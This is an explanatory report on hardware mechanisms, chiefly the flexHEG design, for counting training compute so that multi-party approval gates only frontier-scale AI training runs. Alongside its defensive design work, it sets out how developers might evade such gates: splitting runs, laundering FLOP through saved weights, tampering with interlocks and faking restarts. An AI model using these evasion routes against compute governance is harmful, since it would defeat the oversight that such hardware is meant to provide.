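# Metering and classifying AI workloads so that multi-party authorization applies only to frontier-scale runs

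## What a gate on large AI runs has to recognise

Multi-party authorization allows a computation to go ahead only if a set number of independent parties approve it. Researchers in AI governance have proposed requiring it for the largest AI training runs, which produce the most capable models, so that no single government, company or official could carry one out alone. Each approving party is called a keyholder because it approves by signing digitally with a secret cryptographic key. The gate is the mechanism that holds a computation back until enough keyholders have signed.

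Multi-party authorization would apply only to frontier-scale runs, so the gate has to distinguish them from ordinary computing. This is the hard part, because the chips that train a frontier model can also run chatbots, weather forecasts and hospital research. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) rated multi-party control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and noted that no prototype existed.

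### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights. To train one, developers put specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), through the same short cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass the chips multiply a batch of training examples through the weights and produce predictions. A comparison with the right answers then gives a single number for the error, the loss. In the backward pass the chips work out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly; these sensitivities together form the gradient. The weight update shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

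new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A training run is all the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, even if it is split across many jobs. Fine-tuning is a short additional training run that adapts an existing model. Inference uses a finished model to produce outputs, which takes only forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged.

The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 3,200 years at full speed. Developers therefore link thousands of chips into a cluster. They give different chips different examples and average the gradients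 before each weight update. They also split the model itself across chips, because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Both methods send large amounts of data between chips in every cycle, over links whose capacity is called bandwidth.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes current AI hardware and two large training runs. A current Nvidia rack joins 72 chips through very fast internal links, and network cards connect one rack to the next. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and over 54 days the run was interrupted 466 times, about once every three hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links.

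Set two invented cases beside these. A hospital research group spends two weeks fine-tuning a model that finds tumours on scans, using eight chips. Elsewhere a developer trains a new general-purpose model on 100,000 chips for a month. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the most that each set of chips could do is:

| Workload | Chips | Days | Ceiling in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital fine-tuning job | 8 | 14 | 1 × 10^22 |
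| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 | 56 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3, the 54 days above | 16,000 | 54 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| New frontier model | 100,000 | 30 | 2.6 × 10^26 |

Chips in a real run fall well short of the ceiling. If the 100,000 chips reach 40 per cent of it, training the new model takes just over 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above that size to the government. If the rule uses the same threshold, the developer's run should need approval and the hospital's job should not.

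### Why several keyholders, and why only for the largest runs

One argument for requiring several keyholders is that a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, recommends that developers share AI capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access, and secure their systems even against their own senior executives. A leader who alone controls the most capable models may no longer need the officers, civil servants or engineers who could once have refused to cooperate. Requiring signatures for a new model from people who do not answer to that leader would restore some of the opportunity to refuse.

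*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sketches the mechanism as a "start switch" with shared control. Chips would start a workload only after all the parties had signed it, and the parties could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper cites as precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open. It presents the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It also warns that any shared switch, while restraining a lone actor, would give each holder of a veto great power over technical progress.

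The number of signatures required determines how hard it is to force a run through or to block one. If k of n keyholders must sign, forcing a run through takes k of them and blocking it takes n − k + 1. When all three of three must sign, forcing takes three and blocking takes one. With three of five, each takes three. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security processor beside every AI chip. The licences it could enforce include one that any single government in a group may grant and one that all or a majority must sign. A licence that any one government can grant does not protect against that government, which would approve its own run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more broadly that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over enforcement built into chips, and that civil society organisations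 should have formal seats and access to the audit logs.

Approval takes time and exposes some of the work to outsiders, and it brings very little benefit for small jobs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, count only a handful of organisations at the frontier, typically training on more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips. They consider these few both easier and more desirable to govern than the many startups and academic groups that use the same hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands may be more practical. Checks on anything much smaller would cover modest clusters and even consumer hardware, and would need finer measurement. Baker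 and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues add that anyone bent on a small harmful computation can nearly always find some unrestricted chips, so rules on such computations achieve little.

A gate on large training runs depends on two conditions that *The Closing Window* (2026) states for any training threshold: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models trainable below the threshold must not be dangerous. Whether training is the right activity to gate is a further question, since people gain power only by using a finished model.

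### Approving every chip at once

Authorising all industrial-scale AI hardware together would avoid the need to sort workloads. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a scheme in which manufacturers would build a trusted component into this hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The signatures would be the same for all devices, so nobody could in practice authorise one machine without authorising the rest. The aim would be the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin would turn to this only if liability law proved too weak.

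Such schemes use approvals that expire because the owner cannot forge the signature for a new one. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop.

The hospital would notice nothing in a normal week, but if the keyholders refused authorization, its tumour model would stop along with the frontier run and every chatbot and simulation on industrial AI chips. Keyholders with doubts about one developer could not stop only that developer, and because a refusal would do so much damage, they might tolerate a good deal before refusing. A signing body that did not respond would have the same effect as one that refused. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of multi-party control, and here the problem would be severe, because anyone able to disable one of the three signing bodies for long enough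 could halt the world's industrial AI computing.

Buterin regards the bluntness as an advantage. A government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its own military, and an all-or-nothing signature makes that difficult. He also calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. Somebody must still decide which hardware counts as industrial, but only once per product rather than for every job.

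Chip-by-chip licences are less drastic. In the design of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), each chip contains thousands of small security circuits that enable essential logic only after recent authorization. The chip exports one-time numbers from these circuits, and the authoriser returns a licence valid only for those numbers. An authoriser could therefore renew the licences for the hospital's chips and let a suspect developer's lapse. But the authoriser is approving owners, who can run anything until their licences expire. Petrie and colleagues distinguish a licence required for any use, which they say amounts to a remote off-switch, from one required only for particular high-risk actions, such as very large training runs. Only the narrower kind would let the hospital compute without depending on the keyholders' discretion, and it works only if the hardware can identify the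 action.

### Four questions for a selective gate

A selective gate would let the hospital job run without approval and hold the frontier run until the required parties sign off. Its builders need a reliable way to determine how much computation there is, what kind it is, which jobs belong together, and whether the underlying measurements are accurate.

The amount of computation is the most natural thing to measure first, because the two example jobs differ in it by a factor of ten thousand. A gate also doesn't need to forecast how large a run will become. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule under which the security processor blocks any operation that would take a training run past its limit. A developer could start without signatures and need them only on reaching 10^26 FLOP. By then the developer has a model trained with nearly that much computation, so keyholders who want a say sooner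 need a lower limit.

The gate has to recognise work that is both large and training. A chatbot service that occupies the same 100,000 chips for the same month may perform just as many FLOP without changing a single weight, and a gate that only counted FLOP would stop it. A gate that only detected training would stop the hospital job, which also runs backward passes and updates weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* ranks the checks by difficulty, assuming that a trustworthy log of the chips' operations already exists. It treats the number of linked chips and the number of FLOP behind a given output as fairly simple to establish, and allows about four person-years for basic checks of this sort. It ranks recognising gradient descent, the repeated backward pass and weight update, as harder, and allows ten or more person-years to explore such sophisticated checks.

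A gate also has to recognise which jobs belong to the same run. Llama 3's 466 interruptions show that even an honest developer stops and restarts a run hundreds of times, so a counter that resets with each job might never get near the limit. A dishonest developer could deliberately split a run into smaller jobs, which is called compute structuring, or place the pieces far apart. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that frontier developers prefer to concentrate their hardware in large clusters, but that recent algorithms could let them train at frontier scale on scattered machines. Adding up all the jobs on a cloud service would not solve the problem, because ten thousand hospital jobs could also total 10^26 FLOP without being a single run.

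A better unit is the computation that went into one particular set of weights, but this leaves open how to count earlier computation. The hospital's team probably started from a published model. If that model took 10^26 FLOP to train, counting all the computation behind the weights puts the hospital over the threshold at its first update. If only new computation counts, a developer can build a frontier model through a long chain of modest additions. A workable rule has to fall between the two.

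The party being measured usually owns, houses and maintains the hardware that produces the readings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists some of the attacks this allows: physical tampering to reset a FLOP counter, hidden devices that bridge clusters declared to be separate, and workloads shaped to fool the classification logic. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security "mixed at best". Individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly got past the protections of leading companies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Possible defences include tamper-resistant enclosures, random inspections and attestation, in which the hardware signs statements about its own state that others can check.

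Baker and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of deception, falsely describing a declared workload and not declaring a workload at all, and a verifier has to guard against both. They point out that a rational cheat will target the check least likely to catch the violation, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. The same holds for the four questions, since even a perfect FLOP counter is no use if a developer can split a run into pieces that nobody links.

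### False alarms and misses

A gate can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a permitted workload that the gate holds for approval, such as a hospital's job whose weight updates look like frontier training. A miss is a frontier-scale run that goes ahead without approval.

Because frontier-scale runs are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If a cloud provider runs a million jobs a year and ten of them are frontier-scale, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted jobs would send the keyholders about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real cases. The keyholders could hardly examine each one carefully, and might well start signing without looking.

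Most of those alarms can be avoided without judging what a job is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies two main ways to show that chips are not part of a large training run. One is to show that they are incapable of it, and the other is to classify enough of their working hours as something else. The hospital's eight chips pass the first test because, with only a slow connection to the outside, they cannot contribute usefully to a conventional frontier run, whatever they compute. Petrie and colleagues would write this into a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, so that verifiably small clusters with little outgoing bandwidth could run even without a licence. Authorities could also sign specific workloads as safe in advance, including common simulations and inference on a particular model with its safeguards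 in place. Difficult classification is then needed only for clusters large enough to matter, where false alarms are most likely to come from big inference services and scientific computing.

Engineers can estimate a false-alarm rate from ordinary jobs, whose owners have no reason to disguise them. They need to measure the miss rate against developers who have studied the gate and shaped their runs to get past it, because a classifier that catches every unconcealed training job may still do badly on these. Engineers can usually catch more such runs by setting the gate to flag runs on weaker evidence, but every extra false alarm gives the keyholders a veto over work like the hospital's, which the rule was meant to leave alone.

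## A chip that counts its own operations: the flexHEG design

A gate with a size threshold needs a count of operations that the developer cannot falsify. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), hardware that would keep such a count.

The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple, known as "davidad". In his original version, every AI chip would enforce a set of internationally agreed rules by itself and report to nobody. In the talk *flexHEG*, he describes the aim as security without covert surveillance. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already listed a secure processor, a check on a program's maximum FLOP and rule updates that need several signatures. Petrie and colleagues kept these parts but gave up complete privacy. They doubt that a chip alone can check every rule that matters. They also expect early versions to need occasional inspections,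 which would require a register of the chips' owners and locations.

### Processor, enclosure and interlock

Petrie and colleagues would put a security processor, called the guarantee processor, beside every AI chip to record what the chip does and check it against the rules. Outsiders cannot easily audit a commercial AI chip, because its design is a trade secret, but they could audit a simple processor with a published design. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, James Petrie and Onni Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to redo about 1/192 of the work of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It could then recompute a random sample of results and catch a chip that had not done the calculations its owner declared.

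A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. One design embeds a conductive mesh in the walls and measures its electrical resistance, which changes if someone drills through. The enclosure may only leave evidence of tampering for an inspector, or it may respond by erasing the secret keys inside or by discharging capacitors through the AI chip to destroy it. AI chips are hard to seal because each gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and they break often. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training. If nobody may open the enclosure, each failure removes a chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

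The interlock sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip, so the guarantee processor can follow the flow of data without trusting the chip's internals. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it on the network card, because a third party could make a replacement card without redesigning the chip. An interlock there would miss the traffic on a rack's fast internal links, so the enclosure and the count would have to cover the whole rack as one unit.

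The interlocks also encrypt the data they send and mark it so the receiver can verify its source. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that doing this for all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power.

### Counting across many chips

A training run combines the work of thousands of chips, so no single chip's counter gives its size. Petrie and Aarne want to count all the FLOP that could have influenced a given piece of data, wherever they took place. Their method has four steps.

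1. The operator turns each AI chip off, long enough for its memory to lose everything, and on again. No results of earlier work remain.
2. The interlock creates a session ID for the chip and sets that session's count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session that could have contributed, with a count for each.
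4. The receiving interlock adds any session that is new to it. For a session already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The sum of the log is the computation behind the data. Petrie and Aarne show why each source needs its own entry with a small example. Chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. With a single running tally, B's reply arrives with the figure 3,000, A adds this to its own 2,000, and the total comes to 5,000. Only 3,000 FLOP took place. With separate entries the count comes out right:

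| Event | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | empty |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Keeping the higher count is correct because a session's count only rises, so a later value includes all the earlier work. If A did 500 more FLOP while waiting, its log would hold 2,500 for itself when B's reply arrived with the old figure of 2,000. The interlock would keep 2,500, and the total would be 3,500. In real training, if two chips each kept a single tally and added the other's tally every time they swapped results, the figure would double each cycle. After 100 cycles it would be about 10^30 times too large.

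Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 for the count and one bit to mark whether the source is a chip or outside data. A million entries therefore take about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 and consider small beside the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. But the log grows with the number of sessions, and a long run can have many more sessions than chips. If Meta had power-cycled all 16,000 chips after each of Llama 3's 466 interruptions and resumed from saved weights, the log would have reached about 7.5 million entries, or 210 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarise groups of chips where the log becomes a burden.

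A chip often starts sending a result before it has finished computing it, so the log at the start of the transfer could be out of date by the end. The interlock would add a margin for the remaining work and cut off the transfer if the chip exceeded that margin. The margins do not accumulate, because the receiver takes the highest value for each session rather than adding the values.

Two kinds of error remain. Work that leads to no message does not appear in anyone else's log. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning examples for a model to learn from. More seriously, the method assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of its own chip's FLOP. An interlock monitors the data going in and out, but a chip can do a great deal of work on little data. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the chip's performance counters, scanning the programs sent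 to it, or estimating from its power use. (Which operations should count is a separate problem.) A cruder method would be to assume that the chip ran at full speed whenever it was on. That needs only a reliable clock, but a run that averaged 40 per cent of full speed would be counted as two and a half times its real size, so under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, developers would need approval for such a run at 4 × 10^25.

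### Earlier work disguised as outside data

Every training run takes in data from outside, and the easiest way to cheat the log is to disguise the results of earlier training as that data. Suppose a developer trains a model to just under 10^26 FLOP, saves the weights and power-cycles the chips. The interlock can issue a signed certificate recording the FLOP used to produce the weights, but the developer throws it away and loads the weights as if they were ordinary training data. The count then starts again from zero. Two clusters running at the same time could exchange results in the same way. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and offer two remedies.

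One option is to audit the data. The interlock computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes, and logs it with the amount of data. An auditor later inspects the data behind the hash, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and attests that people produced it. Sampling can be efficient. For a related scheme, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This assumes that the auditor recognises a false record on sight, which is harder if someone has hidden numbers inside plausible text. The paper treats the amount of data that could be hidden in users' prompts as unlimited, because people can type anything.

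The other remedy is to delay data coming from outside the chip. The chip accepts such data only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded its hash some months earlier. Saved weights have no hash until the developer has computed them, so the wait starts when a segment of the run ends. For clusters working in parallel, Petrie and Aarne expect that a delay of even a few seconds could considerably hinder the exchange of data, and the interlock could impose that delay itself by holding data in a buffer. Training methods that rarely exchange updates would be slowed much less.

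Petrie and Aarne calculate that a developer who wants 10^27 FLOP under a limit of 10^26, with a three-month delay at each restart, would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten segments have only nine gaps between them, so the delays total 27 months. With 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak performance, each segment also takes about 29 days to compute, so the whole run lasts about three years.

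The delay still matters. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the computation used in the largest runs has grown more than fourfold a year, which means tenfold in at most 20 months. A developer who cheated in this way would fall behind an unrestricted rival but pull ahead of everyone who kept to the limit. The developer could also use the chips to work on other models during the gaps.

Delay also partly solves the problem of the hospital that starts from a published frontier model. If the model has been public for three months, the hospital can load it as old outside data and start its count from zero. But the same rule also benefits the developer's chain of segments.

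Neither remedy suits small, urgent inputs such as a question to a chatbot. Petrie and Aarne would admit small amounts of unexplained data and log the total to keep it from building up. The allowance has to be far below the size of a model. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, so a cluster allowed one gigabyte of unexplained data a day could load them in a little over two years.

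Both remedies fail if the cheat can break open a single interlock. A compromised device could receive weights with their full log and send them on with an empty one. Over a modern network card, which carries about 100 gigabytes a second, the transfer would take eight seconds for a model the size of Llama 3. Petrie and Aarne designed the weaker, evidence-only enclosure to expose tampering with many devices. They expect that a company intent on cheating would tamper with only a few and report them as lost. Laundering takes only a few, so an inspector would have to account for every device.

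The count stops when a model moves to hardware without flexHEG. Its owner could then continue training it on unmetered chips or merge it with other models. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to improve the model more than a further tenfold increase in computation would. They suggest setting conservative thresholds for exported models. The chips could also refuse to send any model whose count exceeds a set number of FLOP to hardware without the same protections.

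### From a count to a signature

A chip can enforce a limit on its operation count by requiring a signed licence to go past it. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into licences, meters and throttles. The licence is a small file that allows a stated amount of work. The chip holds the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so it can reject forged licences. Each licence has a serial number higher than the last, which prevents the owner from using it twice, and a device number, which prevents its use on other chips. When the allowance runs out, the throttle stops the chip or slows it down. In one version from the research organisation RAND, described by Ansari, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting a countdown in each of the chip's thousands of security circuits. Ansari estimates that 10,000 of these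 would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100.

The flexHEG log allows a limit on the total computation behind one set of weights, which suits a gate on frontier runs better than an allowance for each chip. At 40 per cent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a chip uses up an allowance of 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, whether it belongs to a developer with 100,000 chips or to a hospital with eight. Working on one set of weights, the developer's chips would together reach 10^26 FLOP in the same 29 days, while the hospital's would need about a thousand years.

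An approval process could combine the mechanisms that Petrie, Aarne and O'Gara's group describe. Below the limit, the developer trains without any signature. The chips merge their logs whenever they average gradients, so each guarantee processor has nearly the same total and reaches the limit at nearly the same moment, without a central computer to coordinate them. The processors then block further training operations. The developer sends the keyholders the signed total and whatever else the rules require, and asks for a new ceiling, for example 2 × 10^26 operations. The keyholders sign a licence for that run and ceiling, and training resumes until the count reaches the new ceiling. Developers would no doubt apply early, since leaving 100,000 chips idle is expensive.

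Petrie and Aarne give a short program that checks the signatures on a proposed change to the rules, and the same logic would work for licences. The program computes a hash of the proposed change and goes through the signatures one by one, skipping those from anyone not on the list and any second signature from the same party. It accepts the change once it has counted k valid signatures. O'Gara and colleagues leave for future research how to issue licences jointly and how to check them on hundreds of thousands of chips.

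*Resourced Authority* (2026) applies a similar licence to AI agents in use. People occasionally decide, over a network, how large an allowance to sign, and the chip continuously meters its work against that allowance without needing a connection. The design also fixes a maximum in hardware that no licence can exceed. If a gate on training had such a maximum, even a unanimous vote of the keyholders could not authorise a run beyond it.

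Keyholders who wanted to lower the threshold would have to get the new rule onto chips whose owners would rather not install it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence state the oldest version of the rules it permits, so that a chip with outdated rules stops when its licence runs out. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a change for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make more work for everyone.

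### Counters that chips already have

Nvidia's H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses, and measures link traffic and power use. Engineers use these readings to find out why a program is slow. Ansari says adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to meter workloads but also the weakest against a determined cheat, because anyone with access to the chip's firmware interfaces can reach them.

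The reading passes through the owner's equipment on its way to a regulator. The chip's firmware reads the counter, a driver on the server collects the value, and the owner's monitoring software writes the report. The owner can substitute another number at any of these points, and signing the finished report proves only who sent it. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as one of the larger known cases of such deception by a company. Dozens of employees there worked on modifications that let cars wrongly pass their tests.

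A trustworthy reading has to start and finish inside hardware that the owner cannot alter. The counter must be physically protected and unable to run backwards. Its value must survive a loss of power, because otherwise the owner could use up an allowance, cut the power and use it again. The protected hardware must sign the reading with a key the owner cannot extract, and include a fresh number from the verifier so that the owner cannot replay an old report. FlexHEG's session count, however, returns to zero when the power goes off. This is safe only if the memory is also cleared, since all earlier results must then come back in as outside data. An attacker who preserved the memory through a faked restart would keep the model while the log reset to empty.

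A second measurement, independent of the chip, makes cheating harder. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses sensors on the electricity supply of an Nvidia H200. An owner who altered the chip's counter would also have to make the current match it.

The keyholders also have to trust whoever made the meter. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. They suggest the scheme could still work if overhead rose, for example, from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. However, every extra processor that can lock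 the device also gives its maker a way to sabotage it.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid a jointly trusted processor. They cite a 2026 survey, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Their device would sit where a data centre's network meets the outside world and hash all the traffic. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light and compute nothing, would let the operator see exactly what the inspector receives. The device would provide evidence about external traffic but would not count FLOP, and it relies on physical monitoring to ensure that no other cable leaves the building.

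### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has published a working flexHEG system that counts FLOP across a cluster. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that measured a chip's power use at high resolution. A year later, Ansari classified on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and cited an assessment that found no functional prototypes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) still lists licences with allowances as a proposal.

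*WADJET* (November 2026) comes closest to a working gate. It presents a small prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Commands can reach the accelerator only through a path locked with an authority's key, so a job cannot start without permission. Bulk data bypasses the gate, which keeps the prototype fast, but a flexHEG interlock has to handle the bulk data too, because the log travels with it.

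Several of the components are already in commercial use. Computers check signatures on their firmware before starting, Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock with a licence, and network cards encrypt traffic at full speed. IBM and Private Machines sell sealed cryptographic modules with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Engineers still need to adapt the seals to hot, failure-prone AI chips, get a trustworthy FLOP count from each chip, and make the interlocks keep pace with real training.

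Petrie and Aarne's project estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work, and they put the cost of a serious outside effort at $10 million to $100 million. They thought the system could be deployed in two to four years if the parts fitted existing machines easily. If the parts were built into the AI chips themselves, the new chips would displace the old ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began work. They aimed to have the system ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres of the late 2020s. No prototype had been published by the end of 2026, so that date looks out of reach for anything more than a partial version, such as modified firmware on existing chips.

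### Why a count cannot identify training

Even a perfect count of operations could not distinguish training from inference, because both consist mostly of the same multiplications. But flexHEG does log unrelated work separately. If a chatbot service runs on 100,000 chips, and each rack of 72 chips serves its own users without exchanging data with other racks, each log covers one rack and grows by at most 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP a month.

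A served model's weights come with a count of the operations used to train it, and the chips add the operations for every answer to that count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit and so without needing approval. A rack serving that model at full speed would pass 10^26 after a little over five months and halt, even though the weights had not changed since training. Restarting the rack with the same certified weights would only restart the five months. The rule that Petrie and colleagues propose applies only to training, so the guarantee processor needs some evidence of whether the chips are updating weights.

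## Deciding which operations count, and estimating them from outside

Even if the chips could recognise training and count every operation correctly, the keyholders would still need a rule for which operations belong to the run. Developers use other models to write training data and grade results, and they abandon many experiments. Published counting rules differ on much of this, and the choice of rule can decide whether a developer needs approval for a run near a threshold.

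### The standard estimate

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Each weight accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and about four more operations in the backward pass. Meta trained the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its main run took:

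6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The factor of 6 also depends on a convention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, to match how chip makers usually report speed. Counting it as one would halve the total.

The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts that share at 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If a run comes to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the first method and 1.2 × 10^26 by the second, it is under a limit of 10^26 by one estimate and over it by the other. Erben and colleagues would require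 developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, which here is 1.01 × 10^26, just over the limit.

The simple formula overestimates the compute used to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active weights gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25. The larger figure is impossible, because DeepSeek's chips could have done at most 10^25 FLOP during the run, or about twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for much of the work.

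The difference matters under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. V3 falls below that threshold if only active weights are counted and far above it if all weights are. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) counted only the weights active in each forward pass. The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), refers to the total number of weights but offers the formula only for some dense models. Developers of other models have to work out the operations in each pass.

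Low-precision arithmetic can make an estimate too low. Halving the number of bits in each number typically doubles a chip's speed, so an estimate that uses the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run can miss half the operations. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, does the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, because it holds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues agree, but for BitNet, a design with one-bit weights, they suggest replacing the 6 with about 0.16. That would reduce the estimate for a run of 10^26 operations to 2.7 × 10^24. They derived 0.16 from energy savings rather than from a count of operations, which is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally.

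Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them in the backward pass. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both exclude these repeated operations, but a counter on the chip would include them. If a developer recomputed the whole forward pass, the chip would do about 8 operations per weight and token instead of 6, so a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the official rule would show on the meter as 1.07 × 10^26.

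### What belongs to the run

The Commission generally counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues count a computation if it updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes the broadest count, which would include everything spent on a project except work done only to reduce risks to society and the computation used to produce open resources that already existed.

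**Distillation.** A developer can train a "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which carries more information than the text alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. The Commission does not count the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues would count only the computation the teacher uses to produce outputs for the student. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model can save up to about ten times the computation, and recommend that regulators allow for this. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, regulators could then treat a student trained with 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model.

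**Synthetic data.** Models now write some of the text on which other models train. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much computation as the main training run. The Commission counts the computation used to produce such data if the data are not public, including samples that the developer throws away. Public synthetic data are exempt because they may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, although they note that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training.

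In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Most of the computation can go into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only weight updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the attempts, because the attempts depend on the model's current state. Developers also train separate reward models to score the attempts, and the Commission exempts that training.

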